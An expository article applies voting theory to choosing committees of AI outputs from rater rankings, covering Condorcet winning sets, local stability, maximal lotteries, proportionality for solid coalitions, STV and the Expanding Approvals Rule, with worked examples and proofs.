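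Diss and Mahajne also calculated how often the problem arises if every possible division of voters among the rankings is equally likely. With six candidates and four seats, about 80% of the cases with a stable committee have at least one unacceptable member. Much of this comes from the committee's size. Four members can't all fit into the top three places, so one would be unacceptable even if all raters agreed completely.

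### Can the minority win elsewhere?

One defence of majority selection is that the majority need not always be the same people. A Condorcet winner beats every rival with "perhaps a different majority in each case", as Aziz and colleagues put it. In the 61-rater example, C beats both B and D by 41 votes to 20, but only 21 raters are on the winning side both times. The 20 raters who like B best lose the first comparison and win the second. But in the 55-30-15 example, the same 55 raters win all nine comparisons that matter.

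A rater can also be in the minority on one prompt and in the majority on another. Suppose a developer holds votes on 100 prompts, and each vote splits the raters 55 to 45. If the splits are independent, more than 95% of raters will be on the winning side between 45 and 65 times. If the split is the same every time, the same 45% of raters lose every vote. Real opinions probably fall somewhere in between, so the strength of this defence depends on how correlated raters' views are across prompts.

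McGann (2002), in *The tyranny of the super majority*, argues that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any rule requiring a larger majority. Raising the number of votes needed for a change can only add to the outcomes that a given voter can't overturn by joining with others. A bare majority therefore gives everyone the best guaranteed minimum. McGann also sees an advantage in cycles, where every proposal loses to some other proposal. An excluded group can then offer part of the governing majority a better deal, so nobody has to be a permanent loser.

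This argument is about legislatures and transfers badly to Gehrlein-stable committees. McGann relies on instability to protect minorities, but if a committee is strongly stable, the losing raters can't find a majority that wants to replace a member with an outsider. Raters who compare outputs separately also can't bargain or trade votes. McGann does not defend winner-take-all elections, either, and points out that voters can elect a legislature proportionally and let it decide by majority. A developer could do the equivalent by selecting a proportional committee and then taking majority votes within it.

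Adding seats sometimes helps. In the 55-30-15 example, the stable committee of four is {a1, a2, a3, b1}, which gives Group B its first choice and Group C its second. But b1 gets a seat only because the list has only three a's. If the list contained a fourth secular reply that Group A preferred to b1, that reply would take the seat. A developer who draws many similar answers from one model could easily end up with such a list.

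The majority also controls the order in which minority candidates enter. In the 501–499 election, the eleventh seat goes to c11, which is only the tenth choice of the 499 minority raters. Their favourite, c20, enters only when the committee includes all 20 candidates.

Majority selection makes the most sense for shortlisting, the intended use in *How to choose a non-controversial list with k names*. If the developer will pick one reply from the list and show it to everybody, including a minority favourite helps the minority only if the developer picks it, and then a majority would have preferred another reply. That objection mostly doesn't apply if users choose from the list themselves. In the 501–499 election, the majority could give up c6 to c10 and still keep its five favourites, and the minority would gain its own five.

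### Would a lottery help?

A developer could train a model to vary its answers at random instead of offering a fixed set. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the probabilities with a voting rule called the *maximal lottery*. If we draw one output from a maximal lottery and one from any other lottery, a random rater has at least an even chance of preferring the output from the maximal lottery.

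To write this as a formula, let M(x, y) = N(x, y) − N(y, x) be the margin by which x beats y. The probabilities π form a maximal lottery if

$$\sum_{x}\sum_{y} \pi(x)\,M(x,y)\,\pi'(y) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every lottery } \pi'$$

The formula uses only pairwise margins, and a computer can solve it in polynomial time.

A maximal lottery gives a Condorcet winner probability one. Any lottery that sometimes picks another output has a negative expected margin against the Condorcet winner, so it can't be maximal. In the 55-30-15 example, the maximal lottery always picks a1. In the 501–499 election, it always picks c1, the last choice of 499 raters. Those raters would have been better off with the stable committee, which at least contains c10.

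Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on copies of Gemma 2 2b, a small language model, using 2,048 artificial comparisons of three colours. Two-fifths of the simulated raters ranked red ≻ green ≻ blue, and three-fifths ranked blue ≻ red ≻ green. The model trained with ordinary RLHF almost always answered red, which has the highest Borda score, while the model trained towards a maximal lottery almost always answered blue. The researchers count this as a success because a majority puts blue first, but the minority gets its last choice instead of its first. When the preferences formed a cycle, the lottery-trained model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on one.

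The lottery is more useful to minorities when there is no Condorcet winner. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced a training method that approximates maximal lotteries, and gives an example with three groups that each prefer a different answer. When the groups are equal in size, the method gives each answer a probability of one third. A small change in the groups' shares changes the probabilities only slightly, whereas an RLHF model that fully optimised its reward would always give the same answer.

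Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, this method gives varied answers if and only if there is no Condorcet winner. They also prove that, under the random model they used for cycles, a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers, n, grows. Apart from logarithmic factors, its probability shrinks like 1/√n with three raters and almost like 1/n with many raters. They conclude that the method can preserve minority preferences.

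But varied answers need not include the minority's favourite. Suppose 60 raters put x, y and z above w, and 39 others put w first. Within each group, a third of the raters rank the other answers x ≻ y ≻ z, a third y ≻ z ≻ x, and a third z ≻ x ≻ y. Then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by 66 votes to 33, and all three beat w by 60 to 39. There is no Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery gives x, y and z a probability of one third each and w a probability of zero.

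A developer could instead draw a rater at random and use that rater's favourite. In the 55-30-15 example, this would select a1 55% of the time, b1 30% and c1 15%. The method requires every rater's first choice, which can't be worked out from the pairwise shares. A user from Group B would also get a1 more than half of the time, whereas a menu containing a1 and b1 would offer that user b1 every time.

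## How large a group can be left dissatisfied when the committee is judged as a whole?

In the 501–499 election, the stable committee of ten consists of the ten outputs that 499 raters like least. A committee of c1 and c20 would include every rater's first choice. Gehrlein stability doesn't capture this difference because it compares members with outsiders one pair at a time. We can capture it by judging the committee as a whole and counting the raters who prefer one particular outsider to every member.

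For a committee S and n raters, define the *objecting share* as

$$\delta(S) = \max_{c \notin S}\ \frac{\#\{\text{raters who prefer } c \text{ to every member of } S\}}{n}$$

We take each outsider in turn, find the fraction of raters who prefer it to all the members, and keep the largest fraction. In the 55-30-15 example, this gives:

| Committee | Outsiders with the most support | Objecting share |
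|---|---|---|
| {b1, b2, c1} | a1, a2, a3 | 55% |
| {a1} | b1, b2, c1 | 45% |
| {a1, a2, a3} | b1, b2, c1 | 45% |
| {a1, a2, b1} | c1 | 15% |
| {a1, b1, c1} | none | 0% |

Condorcet winning sets and local stability both limit the share of raters who can be left dissatisfied, but the limits differ. *θ-winning sets* also limit this share, by requiring that for each outsider, more than a fraction θ of the raters prefer some member to that outsider. A Condorcet winning set is a θ-winning set with θ = 1/2.

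| Condition | Number of objectors | Most objectors allowed with 100 raters and 3 seats |
|---|---|---|
| θ-winning set | Fewer than (1 − θ)n | 29 if θ = 0.7 |
| Condorcet winning set | Fewer than n/2 | 49 |
| Local stability, Hare quota | Fewer than the quota | 33 |
| Local stability, Droop quota | Fewer than the quota | 25 |

The weak version of a Condorcet winning set also allows exactly n/2.

### A majority can be satisfied with very little

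*Condorcet Winning Sets*, by Elkind, Lang and Saffidine, introduced both kinds of winning set. Its motivating example is a department that can't find a seminar time that suits everyone. The department could alternate between two times, chosen so that every member of staff can attend at least one. The committee is then a set of alternatives, and each person judges it by the one they like best.

They also give an equivalent definition, which renames the highest-ranked committee member on each ballot [S] and deletes the other committee members. The committee S is a Condorcet winning set if and only if [S] is a Condorcet winner in the resulting election. Adding a member to S never moves [S] down a ballot, so any larger committee that contains a Condorcet winning set is also one.

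A Condorcet winner is therefore a Condorcet winning set by itself. In the 55-30-15 example, {a1} qualifies, although a1 is Group B's last choice and Group C's fourth. The 45 raters in those two groups get nothing they like, and the developer could fill the remaining two seats with any outputs and the committee would still qualify.

A developer with a fixed number of seats can choose the committee with the smallest objecting share, rather than accept any committee that passes. This rule can leave out a Condorcet winner. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, two raters rank a ≻ c ≻ b, two rank b ≻ c ≻ a, and one ranks c ≻ a ≻ b. Output c beats each of the others by three votes to two, and the Gehrlein-stable pair is {a, c}. But the two raters who put b first object to that pair, while only one rater objects to {a, b}, so the rule picks {a, b}. Output c is a good compromise if everyone must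 get the same reply, but when the committee has two seats, {a, b} gives four of the five raters their first choice.

### How many outputs are enough for a majority

A Condorcet winner may not exist, so one output is not always enough. It is less obvious that a committee of some fixed size is always enough, however many raters and outputs there are.

Elkind and colleagues began with a simple method. If the number of raters is odd, no two outputs can tie, so some output beats at least half of the others by majority. The method puts that output on the committee, removes it and everything it beats from the list, and repeats with what is left. The list at least halves each time, so with m outputs the committee has at most log₂ m members, rounded up. That is 7 members for 100 outputs and 10 for 1,000. Each output left off the committee loses to some member by majority. This is more than a Condorcet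 winning set requires, because the raters who make up the majority against an output may prefer different members to it.

A closer count gives a better result for short lists. If the number of raters is odd, two outputs are always enough for a list of up to 6, and three for a list of up to 14.

Two outputs are not always enough. Elkind and colleagues prove this with 15 raters and 15 outputs, divided into three families of five called F, G and H. Each rater ranks whole families in the order FGH, GHF or HFG, and orders the outputs within every family by the same rotation of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Each of the 15 combinations of family order and rotation occurs once.

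If both committee members come from one family, say F, then the ten raters with the orders GHF and HFG prefer every output in H to both. If one member comes from F and the other from G, most raters prefer the output just before the F member in the rotation to both members. Only the three raters whose rotation starts with the F member rank that output below the F member, and only the five raters with the order GHF rank it below the G member. One rater belongs to both groups, so seven raters prefer at least one member to that output, and the other eight prefer the output to both members. The same argument applies to the other pairs of families.

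Geist (2014), in *Finding Preference Profiles of Condorcet Dimension k via SAT*, found the smallest such case, which has six raters and six outputs. The search used a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. A similar search for an election that needs four outputs did not finish in a reasonable time.

Charikar, Lassota and colleagues later lowered the upper limit in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024), proving that six outputs are always enough, however long the list. Haoyu Song, Thành Nguyen and Young-San Lin reduced this to five in *A Few Good Choices* (2026).

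These theorems also make the search practical. Since a Condorcet winning set of at most five outputs always exists, a computer can find one by checking every committee of five. There are 15,504 such committees for 20 outputs and about 75 million for 100.

### Why five are enough

Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026), in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, give a short version of the proof. It shows that for any k and any number t between 0 and 1, some committee of at most k candidates has

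$$\delta(S) \le 1 - t + t^k$$

The proof uses a lottery over the candidates to find the committee. For each rater, the candidates fill a line from 0 to 1 in order from worst to best, each taking up a block as wide as its probability in the lottery. A candidate's *rank* for that rater is the left edge of its block, which is the chance that the lottery draws a candidate the rater likes less.

For example, suppose a rater has the ranking a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d, and a lottery draws a, b, c and d with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. The block for d runs from 0 to 0.4, c from 0.4 to 0.5, b from 0.5 to 0.8, and a from 0.8 to 1. The ranks are therefore 0 for d, 0.4 for c, 0.5 for b and 0.8 for a. If t = 0.6, only a ranks above t.

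**Choosing the lottery.** We want a lottery in which every candidate ranks above t for at most a share 1 − t of the raters. This is true on average in any lottery: the blocks that start beyond t have a total width of at most 1 − t, so a randomly drawn candidate ranks that high for at most a share 1 − t of the raters. The average could still hide one candidate that ranks high for nearly everybody. To rule this out, we look for a lottery that draws only from the candidates that rank above t for the most raters. Changing the probabilities also changes the ranks, so it isn't obvious that such a lottery exists, but a standard result, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, guarantees one. All the candidates it can draw tie for the maximum, so the maximum equals the average and is at most 1 − t. (A full proof has to treat candidates whose rank is exactly t with some care.)

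Suppose we draw k candidates independently from this lottery. A drawn candidate *covers* a rater if everything the rater likes better ranks above t. In the example, b covers the rater because only a is better, and a's rank is 0.8, but c does not, because b is better and its rank is only 0.5. Drawing a candidate is like picking a random point on the rater's line and taking the block that contains it. If the point is beyond t, every better block starts beyond t, so the candidate covers the rater. One draw therefore fails to cover the rater with probability at most t, and all k draws fail with probability at most t^k. On average, the committee leaves at most a share t^k of the raters uncovered, so at least one possible committee leaves no more than that share uncovered.

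For any output outside that committee, the raters who prefer it to every member are either uncovered or covered. Uncovered raters make up at most a share t^k of all raters. Covered raters in this group must rank the outside output above t, which at most a share 1 − t of all raters do. The whole group is therefore at most a share t^k + (1 − t) of all raters.

The best choice of t is k^(−1/(k−1)). For k = 5, t is about 0.669 and the bound is 0.331 + 0.134, or about 0.465, so five candidates are enough to bring the bound below one half. For k = 4, the bound is about 0.528, slightly above one half.

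Song and colleagues originally found the lottery using a market model in which each rater has a budget and a personal price for each candidate. The proof for six seats used a weaker tool, the minimax theorem for two-player games, and its formula requires at least 5.77 seats, which rounds up to six.

The theorem gives minorities only modest protection. With five seats, it still allows 46 of 100 raters to prefer the same rejected output to every output on the committee. But it holds for every possible set of rankings, and the best committee for a particular group of raters often leaves far fewer of them dissatisfied.

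### Three, four or five

Nobody has found an election that needs more than three outputs. Charikar and colleagues conjecture that three are always enough, whereas Elkind and colleagues had expected that the number needed could be arbitrarily large.

The conjecture is still open. Colinot and Newman (2026), in *Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs*, give five as the best proved limit and describe the exact number as unknown. Epoch AI's page *Condorcet Winning Sets* lists finding an election that needs four outputs as an unsolved problem. A proposed example is easy to check because a computer only has to show that every committee of three fails.

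Zilberstein and colleagues used automated reasoning to work on the gap in *MILP the Gap* (2026) and *Is Four Enough?*. *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (De Azevedo and Hennebelle, 2026) describes the computational results as suggesting four, which would still leave a gap between three and four.

More generally, the conjecture says that for any number of seats k, some committee has an objecting share of at most 2/(k+1). No smaller bound would work. With three seats, for example, the bound is 1/2. Suppose the raters form two equal groups that each care only about their own long list of outputs. Within each group, the rankings are the rotations of its list, with one rater for each rotation. One of the groups gets at most one of the three seats. If that group has 100 raters and one seat, 99 of them prefer the output just before their committee member in the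 rotation, so nearly half of all the raters object. Longer lists bring the share as close to half as we like.

| Seats | Proved: some committee does at least this well | Some elections force a share close to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 46.5% | 33.3% |
| 6 | 41.8% | 28.6% |
| 7 | 38.0% | 25.0% |

The shares of raters in the right-hand column are almost twice a Droop quota, so no theorem can guarantee that every group of that size will find some committee member satisfactory.

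### Preferences on a map

Stronger guarantees are possible if preferences have some structure. Suppose outputs sit on a map, with bluntness on one axis and length on the other, and each rater prefers outputs closer to their own ideal point. If only one axis matters, the output closest to the middle rater is a Condorcet winner. With two axes there may be no Condorcet winner, but four outputs are enough for a stable committee.

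Lassota, Vetta and von Stengel (2024), in *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces*, prove this for raters who add up the distances along the two axes. Draw a vertical line with half of the raters on either side, and a horizontal line that does the same. In each of the four quarters, select the output closest to the point where the lines cross. Any rejected output in the upper right quarter is further right than the selected one by at least as much as it is further up, or the reverse. In the first case everyone to the left of the vertical line prefers the selected output, and in the second everyone below the horizontal line does, so at least half of the raters prefer it in both cases. The same limit holds if raters look only at the axis with the larger distance. The journal version states a limit of three, which Lassota and colleagues have since corrected to four.

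For ordinary straight-line distance, de Azevedo and Hennebelle also prove a limit of four. They use a known geometric result that, for any set of raters on the map, there are four points such that every convex region containing more than half of the raters contains at least one of the points. The committee consists of the output closest to each point. For any output outside the committee, the places on the map that are closer to it than to every committee member form a convex region. If that region held more than half of the raters, it would contain one of the four points, which is impossible because the output closest to that point is on the committee.

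The figure falls to three when the raters themselves are the candidates and the distance between two of them is the sum of their differences along each axis. This could fit a project in which each rater writes their ideal reply and the developer selects from those replies.

These results cover only maps with two axes, which is a real restriction. Lassota and colleagues show that any set of rankings fits on a map with enough axes, but two may not be enough. Raters who agree on bluntness and length may still disagree about religion, which could require a third axis.

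### When no committee is locally stable

A majority threshold stays at half regardless of the number of seats. Local stability lowers the threshold as the committee grows, which is more useful to a minority, but a locally stable committee may not exist.

Aziz and colleagues give a family of elections without one. The smallest has 20 raters, eight outputs and five seats, so the Hare and Droop quotas are both 4. I have renamed two of the outputs v and w.

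| Raters | Top of the ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | v ≻ w |
| 4 | w ≻ v |
| 2 each | x1 ≻ y1 ≻ z1, y1 ≻ z1 ≻ x1, z1 ≻ x1 ≻ y1 |
| 2 each | x2 ≻ y2 ≻ z2, y2 ≻ z2 ≻ x2, z2 ≻ x2 ≻ y2 |

Each cycle of three needs two seats. If x1 were the only member from its cycle, the four raters who prefer z1 to x1 would prefer z1 to the entire committee, and four raters are enough for an objection. The two cycles therefore need four seats, and v and w need one each because each is the first choice of four raters. That makes six seats, but the committee has only five. With a sixth seat, {v, w, x1, y1, x2, y2} would be locally stable.

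Aziz and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a locally stable committee exists is NP-hard, as is deciding whether a weakly Gehrlein-stable one exists. If the list of candidates is short, a computer can still check every possible committee.

This problem does not arise when preferences are single-peaked or single-crossing. The raters can then be ordered along a line, and the committee can consist of the favourite of every rater whose position is a multiple of the Droop quota. An unselected output that falls between two selected ones can attract only the raters between the two raters whose favourites those are, and they are always too few to meet the quota.

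In the earlier example with 61 raters and five replies from gentle to blunt, the quota for three seats is 16. The 16th, 32nd and 48th raters like B, C and D best, respectively, so these replies form the committee, which includes every rater's first choice. The Gehrlein-stable committee {C, D, E} left out B.

### How close a committee can get

If local stability is sometimes impossible, we can ask for a committee that comes within a limited factor of it. A committee is *c-stable* if its objecting share is below c/k. With c = 1, this is local stability for the Hare quota, apart from rounding. The smallest c for which every election is known to have a c-stable committee has fallen from 16 to 9.82 and then to 4.91.

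The first of these came from Jiang, Munagala and Wang in 2020. As Charikar and colleagues explain, the method fills the committee in rounds. The first round uses half of the seats and sets aside the quarter of the raters who like the result least. Among the other raters, those who prefer any given outsider make up less than 8/k of the electorate. The second round uses a quarter of the seats, looks only at the raters set aside, and adds at most 4/k to that share. The rounds continue, and 8/k + 4/k + 2/k + … adds up to 16/k.

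The bound of 4.91/k combines this idea with the proof for five candidates. Write α(k) for the smallest objecting share that some committee of k can achieve in the worst election. If we fill ℓ seats first, then

$$\alpha(k) \le 1 - t + t^{\ell}\,\alpha(k-\ell)$$

The first ℓ members leave at most a share t^ℓ of the raters uncovered. The remaining k − ℓ members are chosen for those raters alone, and at most a fraction α(k − ℓ) of them still object. As before, the covered raters contribute at most 1 − t.

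For large committees, the constant 4.91 corresponds to using about 72% of the seats in the first round, which leaves about 8% of the raters uncovered. The other 28% of the seats go to these raters and are divided by the same method. The covered raters add about 3.51/k to the objecting share, and the uncovered raters add about 1.40/k. Colinot and Newman reach the same constant with a different argument, developed from a proof that the AI model GPT-Astra found for a related graph problem.

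For 100 raters, the bounds work out as follows. The column for a single round uses the formula 1 − t + t^k.

| Seats | Hare quota | Objecting share from 4.91/k | From a single round | Some elections force close to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 98.2% | 46.5% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 49.1% | 30.3% | 18.2% |
| 20 | 5 | 24.6% | 18.9% | 9.5% |

With four seats or fewer, 4.91/k is above 100%, so it rules out nothing. With five seats, it rules out only near-unanimous objections. The single-round formula is better for every committee of up to 57 seats, which surely includes any menu a user would read. The main value of 4.91/k is theoretical, because it shows that the worst objecting share shrinks in proportion to 1/k as the committee grows, while the single-round formula shrinks more slowly.

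Even at 20 seats, the best guarantee in the table allows 18 of the 100 raters to object, more than three times the Hare quota.

### Random elections are much easier

Typical elections may be far less troublesome than worst-case ones, which are carefully built. Elkind and colleagues simulated elections in which each rater independently picked a random ranking of up to 100 candidates. All of these elections had a Condorcet winning set of one or two candidates. With 15 candidates and 101 raters, 39.6% of elections had a Condorcet winner and the rest needed a set of two.

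In a random ranking, any given output outside a pair has a one-in-three chance of coming above both members. If many raters rank at random, about a third of them will therefore object to the pair, well short of half. Almost any pair passes, even one picked blindly, so passing is weak evidence of a pair's quality.

The same reasoning gives an objecting share of about 1/(k+1) for k seats when there are many raters and a fixed list of candidates. *Winning in the Limit* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, with a fixed number of raters and a huge list of candidates. It argues that this case fits RLHF better because a language model can produce far more answers than there are people to rank them. The best achievable objecting share is then about 1/k, or 20% with five seats, compared with 16.7% in the first case and a worst-case guarantee of 46.5%.

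The share can't be much lower than 1/k. When the list is long enough, every output almost certainly has a rival that all the raters, except at most one, prefer to it. In any committee of k, at least 1/k of the raters share the same favourite member. All of them, except perhaps one, prefer that member's rival to the whole committee.

These two shares, 1/(k+1) and 1/k, are the fractions behind the Droop and Hare quotas, so in random elections a developer can usually get close to local stability. But independent random rankings contain no real groups. Raters who share a religion or a political outlook will rank many outputs alike, and a developer should worry about excluding them. I treat the random results as evidence that the worst cases are rare among unstructured preferences, not as an estimate for actual raters.

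### What a group can and can't count on

Local stability guarantees nothing to a group smaller than the quota. In the 55-30-15 example, {a1, a2, b1} is locally stable for the Droop quota of 26, because only the 15 raters in Group C prefer c1 to all three members. These raters still do reasonably well, since b1 is their second choice. But the committee would be locally stable even if they ranked a1, a2 and b1 in the bottom three places, because the objecting share would still be 15%.

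A large group can be left dissatisfied if its members don't agree on an alternative outside the committee. Suppose 40 of 100 raters belong to four religious traditions, ten in each, and each of the 40 prefers dozens of replies from their own tradition to any of the committee's three secular replies. If no reply appeals to more than one tradition, no reply outside the committee has more than ten supporters among them. The committee can therefore be locally stable even though 40 raters dislike every reply in it.

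A large group can count on only one acceptable option. Aziz and colleagues point out that if all raters have the same ranking, a committee of the best output and the k − 1 worst ones is locally stable. They also show that if two equal groups each have their own list of outputs, any committee that includes both groups' favourites is locally stable. With ten seats, one group could therefore get nine and the other only one.

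A low objecting share doesn't guarantee good members, either. Elkind and colleagues give an example with three raters, whose rankings are x ≻ w ≻ y ≻ z, y ≻ z ≻ x ≻ w, and z ≻ x ≻ w ≻ y. If the committee is {w, z}, at most one rater prefers any given outsider to both members, so the objecting share is one third, and no pair has a lower share. Yet all three raters prefer the outsider x to w.

These weaknesses matter little if each user picks one reply from a menu, but they matter more if the company assigns the outputs at random. Aziz and colleagues define a stricter condition, *full local stability*, for groups large enough to deserve several seats. Under this condition, such a group can also object by proposing several candidates at once, some of which may already be on the committee.

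## Which rules give groups of raters seats in proportion to their size?

Under local stability, two groups of 50 raters can divide ten seats nine to one, because the group with one seat has an output it likes. A fair split requires a condition on how many seats each group gets. The usual one is *proportionality for solid coalitions* (PSC), which goes back to the philosopher Michael Dummett in 1984. If each group ranks its own outputs above the other group's, PSC gives each group five seats.

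### Solid coalitions and their seats

A group of raters is a *solid coalition* for a set of candidates C′ if everyone in the group ranks every candidate in C′ above every candidate outside it. They don't have to agree on the order within C′. Aziz and Lee (2017), in *The Expanding Approvals Rule*, define PSC for a quota q. A committee W satisfies it if, for every whole number ℓ and every solid coalition of at least ℓq raters,

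$$|W \cap C'| \ge \min(\ell, |C'|)$$

So a coalition worth ℓ quotas gets ℓ of its candidates, or all of them if it supports fewer than ℓ. The Hare version sets the quota q at n/k, and the Droop version sets it just above n/(k+1), without rounding up to a whole rater. Rounding up could reduce the number of seats a larger group can claim. With 100 raters and three seats, a group of 51 is worth two quotas of just over 25 but not two quotas of 26, so rounding up would leave a majority of raters with no claim to a majority of seats, which would be odd.

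In the 55-30-15 example, Group A contains two Droop quotas and is a solid coalition for {a1, a2}, so both must be on the committee. Group B contains one quota and ranks b1 first, so b1 must be on it too. These fill the three seats, so {a1, a2, b1} is the only committee that satisfies PSC at the Droop quota.

The Hare quota is less strict. Group A is entitled to one seat, which must go to a1. Group B is too small to earn a seat alone, but groups B and C together form a solid coalition of 45 for {b1, b2, c1}, so the committee must include at least one of those three. Nine committees meet these requirements, including {a1, a2, b1} and {a1, b1, c1}.

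The committee {a1, a2, a3} fails PSC at both quotas because it contains none of b1, b2 and c1. It is the only Gehrlein-stable committee of three, in either the strong or the weak sense, so no committee of three in this election satisfies both PSC and Gehrlein stability. The same conflict occurs at the Droop quota in the earlier election with seven raters and two seats, where PSC requires {a, c} and Gehrlein stability requires {b, c}.

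Aziz and Lee point out that several papers attribute a weaker condition to Dummett, which covers only coalitions for sets of at most ℓ candidates. The difference matters for minorities. At the Hare quota, {a1, a2, a3} meets the weaker condition, because groups B and C are worth one seat but agree on a set of three outputs. *Coalitions, Stability, and Majority Jackpots* uses the weaker condition to place proportional and majority rules on one chart. One axis is the share of raters who agree on a set, and the other is the share of seats they can fill with it. Dummett's condition is the diagonal, where the two shares are equal. Winner-take-all is a single point, where just over half of the raters get every seat.

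### Full local stability

PSC protects only groups that rank the same set on top. *Full local stability* covers any group whose members would all gain from the same proposal. Each rater compares a proposed set T of ℓ candidates with the ℓ committee members they like best. The rater prefers T if the two sets can be paired so that every candidate in T is at least as good as its partner and at least one is better. A committee is fully locally stable if, for each ℓ from 1 to k, at most ℓn/(k+1) raters prefer any one T.

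With ℓ = 1, this is ordinary local stability. Larger values of ℓ rule out the worst committees it allows. If all raters have the same ranking, only the committee of their top k candidates passes. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, 16 raters fill four seats. Eight rank x1 to x4 highest, four rank y1 to y4 highest, and four rank z1 to z4 highest. Only {x1, x2, y1, z1} is fully locally stable. In the 55-30-15 example, the condition again leaves only {a1, a2, b1}.

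Full local stability implies PSC at the Droop quota. Suppose a solid coalition is worth ℓ seats and supports at least ℓ candidates, but has fewer than ℓ of them on the committee. The coalition can propose those members plus enough other candidates it supports to make ℓ. Every rater in the coalition prefers the new candidates to the members they replace, so the committee isn't fully locally stable.

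A fully locally stable committee may not exist, since even a locally stable committee, which meets a weaker condition, may not. Aziz and colleagues proved that checking whether a given committee is fully locally stable is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every input. By contrast, some committee always satisfies PSC, and PSC is quick to check from complete rankings.

### How Single Transferable Vote finds such a committee

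Single Transferable Vote (STV) is a nineteenth-century method that Australia, Ireland and Malta use for national elections. Each rater starts with one vote, which goes to their favourite among the candidates still in the running. A candidate with at least a quota of votes takes a seat, and its supporters' votes shrink so that together they lose one quota. The rest of each vote moves to the next candidate on that ballot. If nobody has a quota, the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated and those votes transfer in full. The count ends when the seats are full or when the remaining candidates exactly fill them.

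Here is the count for the 55-30-15 example with a quota of 26:

| Round | a1 | a2 | a3 | b1 | b2 | c1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 15 | a1 takes a seat and 29 votes move to a2 |
| 2 | – | 29 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 15 | b1 takes a seat and 4 votes move to b2 |
| 3 | – | 29 | 0 | – | 4 | 15 | a2 takes the last seat |

After the first round, each Group A ballot is worth 29/55 of a vote, or about 0.53. Together, these ballots are enough to win the group a second seat but not a third.

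With a Hare quota of 34, the count takes longer to reach the same result. Output a1 transfers only 21 votes, and no other output reaches 34. The count eliminates a3 and b2, which have no votes, and then c1, which has 15. This leaves a2 and b1 to take the last two seats.

To see why STV satisfies PSC, take a solid coalition worth ℓ quotas that supports at least ℓ candidates.

1. As long as any of its candidates is still in the running, none of its votes go elsewhere. Each seat that its candidates win costs the coalition at most one quota.
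2. Suppose eliminations have gone so far that its winners and its remaining candidates together number exactly ℓ. If j have won, the coalition still has at least ℓ − j quotas of votes for the other ℓ − j candidates, so at least one of them has a full quota.
3. STV eliminates nobody while some candidate has a quota, so all ℓ eventually win seats.
4. The seats can't run out first. Filling all k seats uses up k quotas, which leaves less than one quota in the whole electorate.

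To give groups seats in proportion to their size, a count that uses up votes as it fills seats must be able to reduce a ballot's weight by a fraction. Aziz and Lee give an example with ten raters and seven seats, in which six raters rank the same four candidates on top in the same order and so deserve four seats. The quota, or number of votes a seat requires, is between 1.25 and 1.43. A count that removes only whole ballots therefore removes two for each seat and uses up the group's six ballots after three seats.

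Extra support can also make a candidate lose under STV, which should worry anyone using it on outputs. In another of their examples, 100 raters fill one seat, with 35 ranking a first, 33 ranking c first and 32 ranking b first. STV eliminates b, whose votes split evenly, and a beats c by 51 to 49. If two raters who had ranked c ≻ a ≻ b move a to the top, c drops to 31 votes and STV eliminates it instead of b. Most of c's votes then go to b, which beats a by 60 to 40.

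### The Expanding Approvals Rule

Aziz and Lee designed the Expanding Approvals Rule partly to reduce this problem. Unlike STV, it eliminates no candidates. At first each rater supports only their top choice. A candidate with at least a quota of support wins a seat, and its supporters' votes shrink as in STV. When no remaining candidate has a quota, each rater also supports their second choice, then their third, and so on. If several candidates have a quota at once, the seat goes to the one with the most first places, with second places and lower ones breaking ties.

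The following example has nine raters and three seats:

| Raters | Top of the ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | c1 ≻ c2 ≻ c3 |
| 1 | c2 ≻ c3 ≻ c1 |
| 1 | c3 ≻ c1 ≻ d1 ≻ c2 |
| 6 | e1 ≻ e2 ≻ e3 ≻ e4 |

The rule's default quota here is about 2.33. Output e1 has six supporters and takes the first seat, which leaves those supporters with 3.67 votes. When the raters support their top two outputs, e2 reaches the quota and takes the second seat, which leaves its supporters with 1.33 votes. When they support their top three, c1 and c3 each have three votes, and c1 wins on the tie-break.

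The first three raters narrowly miss being a solid coalition for {c1, c2, c3}, because one of them ranks d1 above c2. PSC therefore allows the committee {e1, e2, e3}, and a rule that Dummett himself proposed, the Quota Borda System, selects it. Real raters who mostly agree will often have one stray output in their rankings, so it is a real advantage that the Expanding Approvals Rule still gives them a seat. (STV also does so here.)

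The rule satisfies proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC) and handles rankings with ties. With a single seat, moving the winner up a ballot never makes it lose. With several seats, this holds only if the other winners keep their ranks.

### Adding a seat without dropping a member

A user who presses "show more" expects the outputs already on the screen to stay there. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024), in *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences*, call this property *committee monotonicity*, which is the same as enlargement consistency. Neither STV nor the Expanding Approvals Rule has it. Both use a quota that changes with the number of seats.

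Suppose three groups of 33 raters each have the rankings a ≻ d, b ≻ d and c ≻ d, with all other outputs ranked lower. Output d is the Condorcet winner and an obvious choice for a single seat. But with three seats, each group is entitled to one, so PSC requires {a, b, c}. A rule that satisfies PSC and never drops a member as seats are added therefore cannot choose d, even for a single seat.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on the use. *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2015) calls committee monotonicity imperative for choosing the finalists of a competition, but says it may rule out a truly representative committee. For example, if opinions run along a line, the best single member is in the middle, while the best pair may be one moderate from each side.

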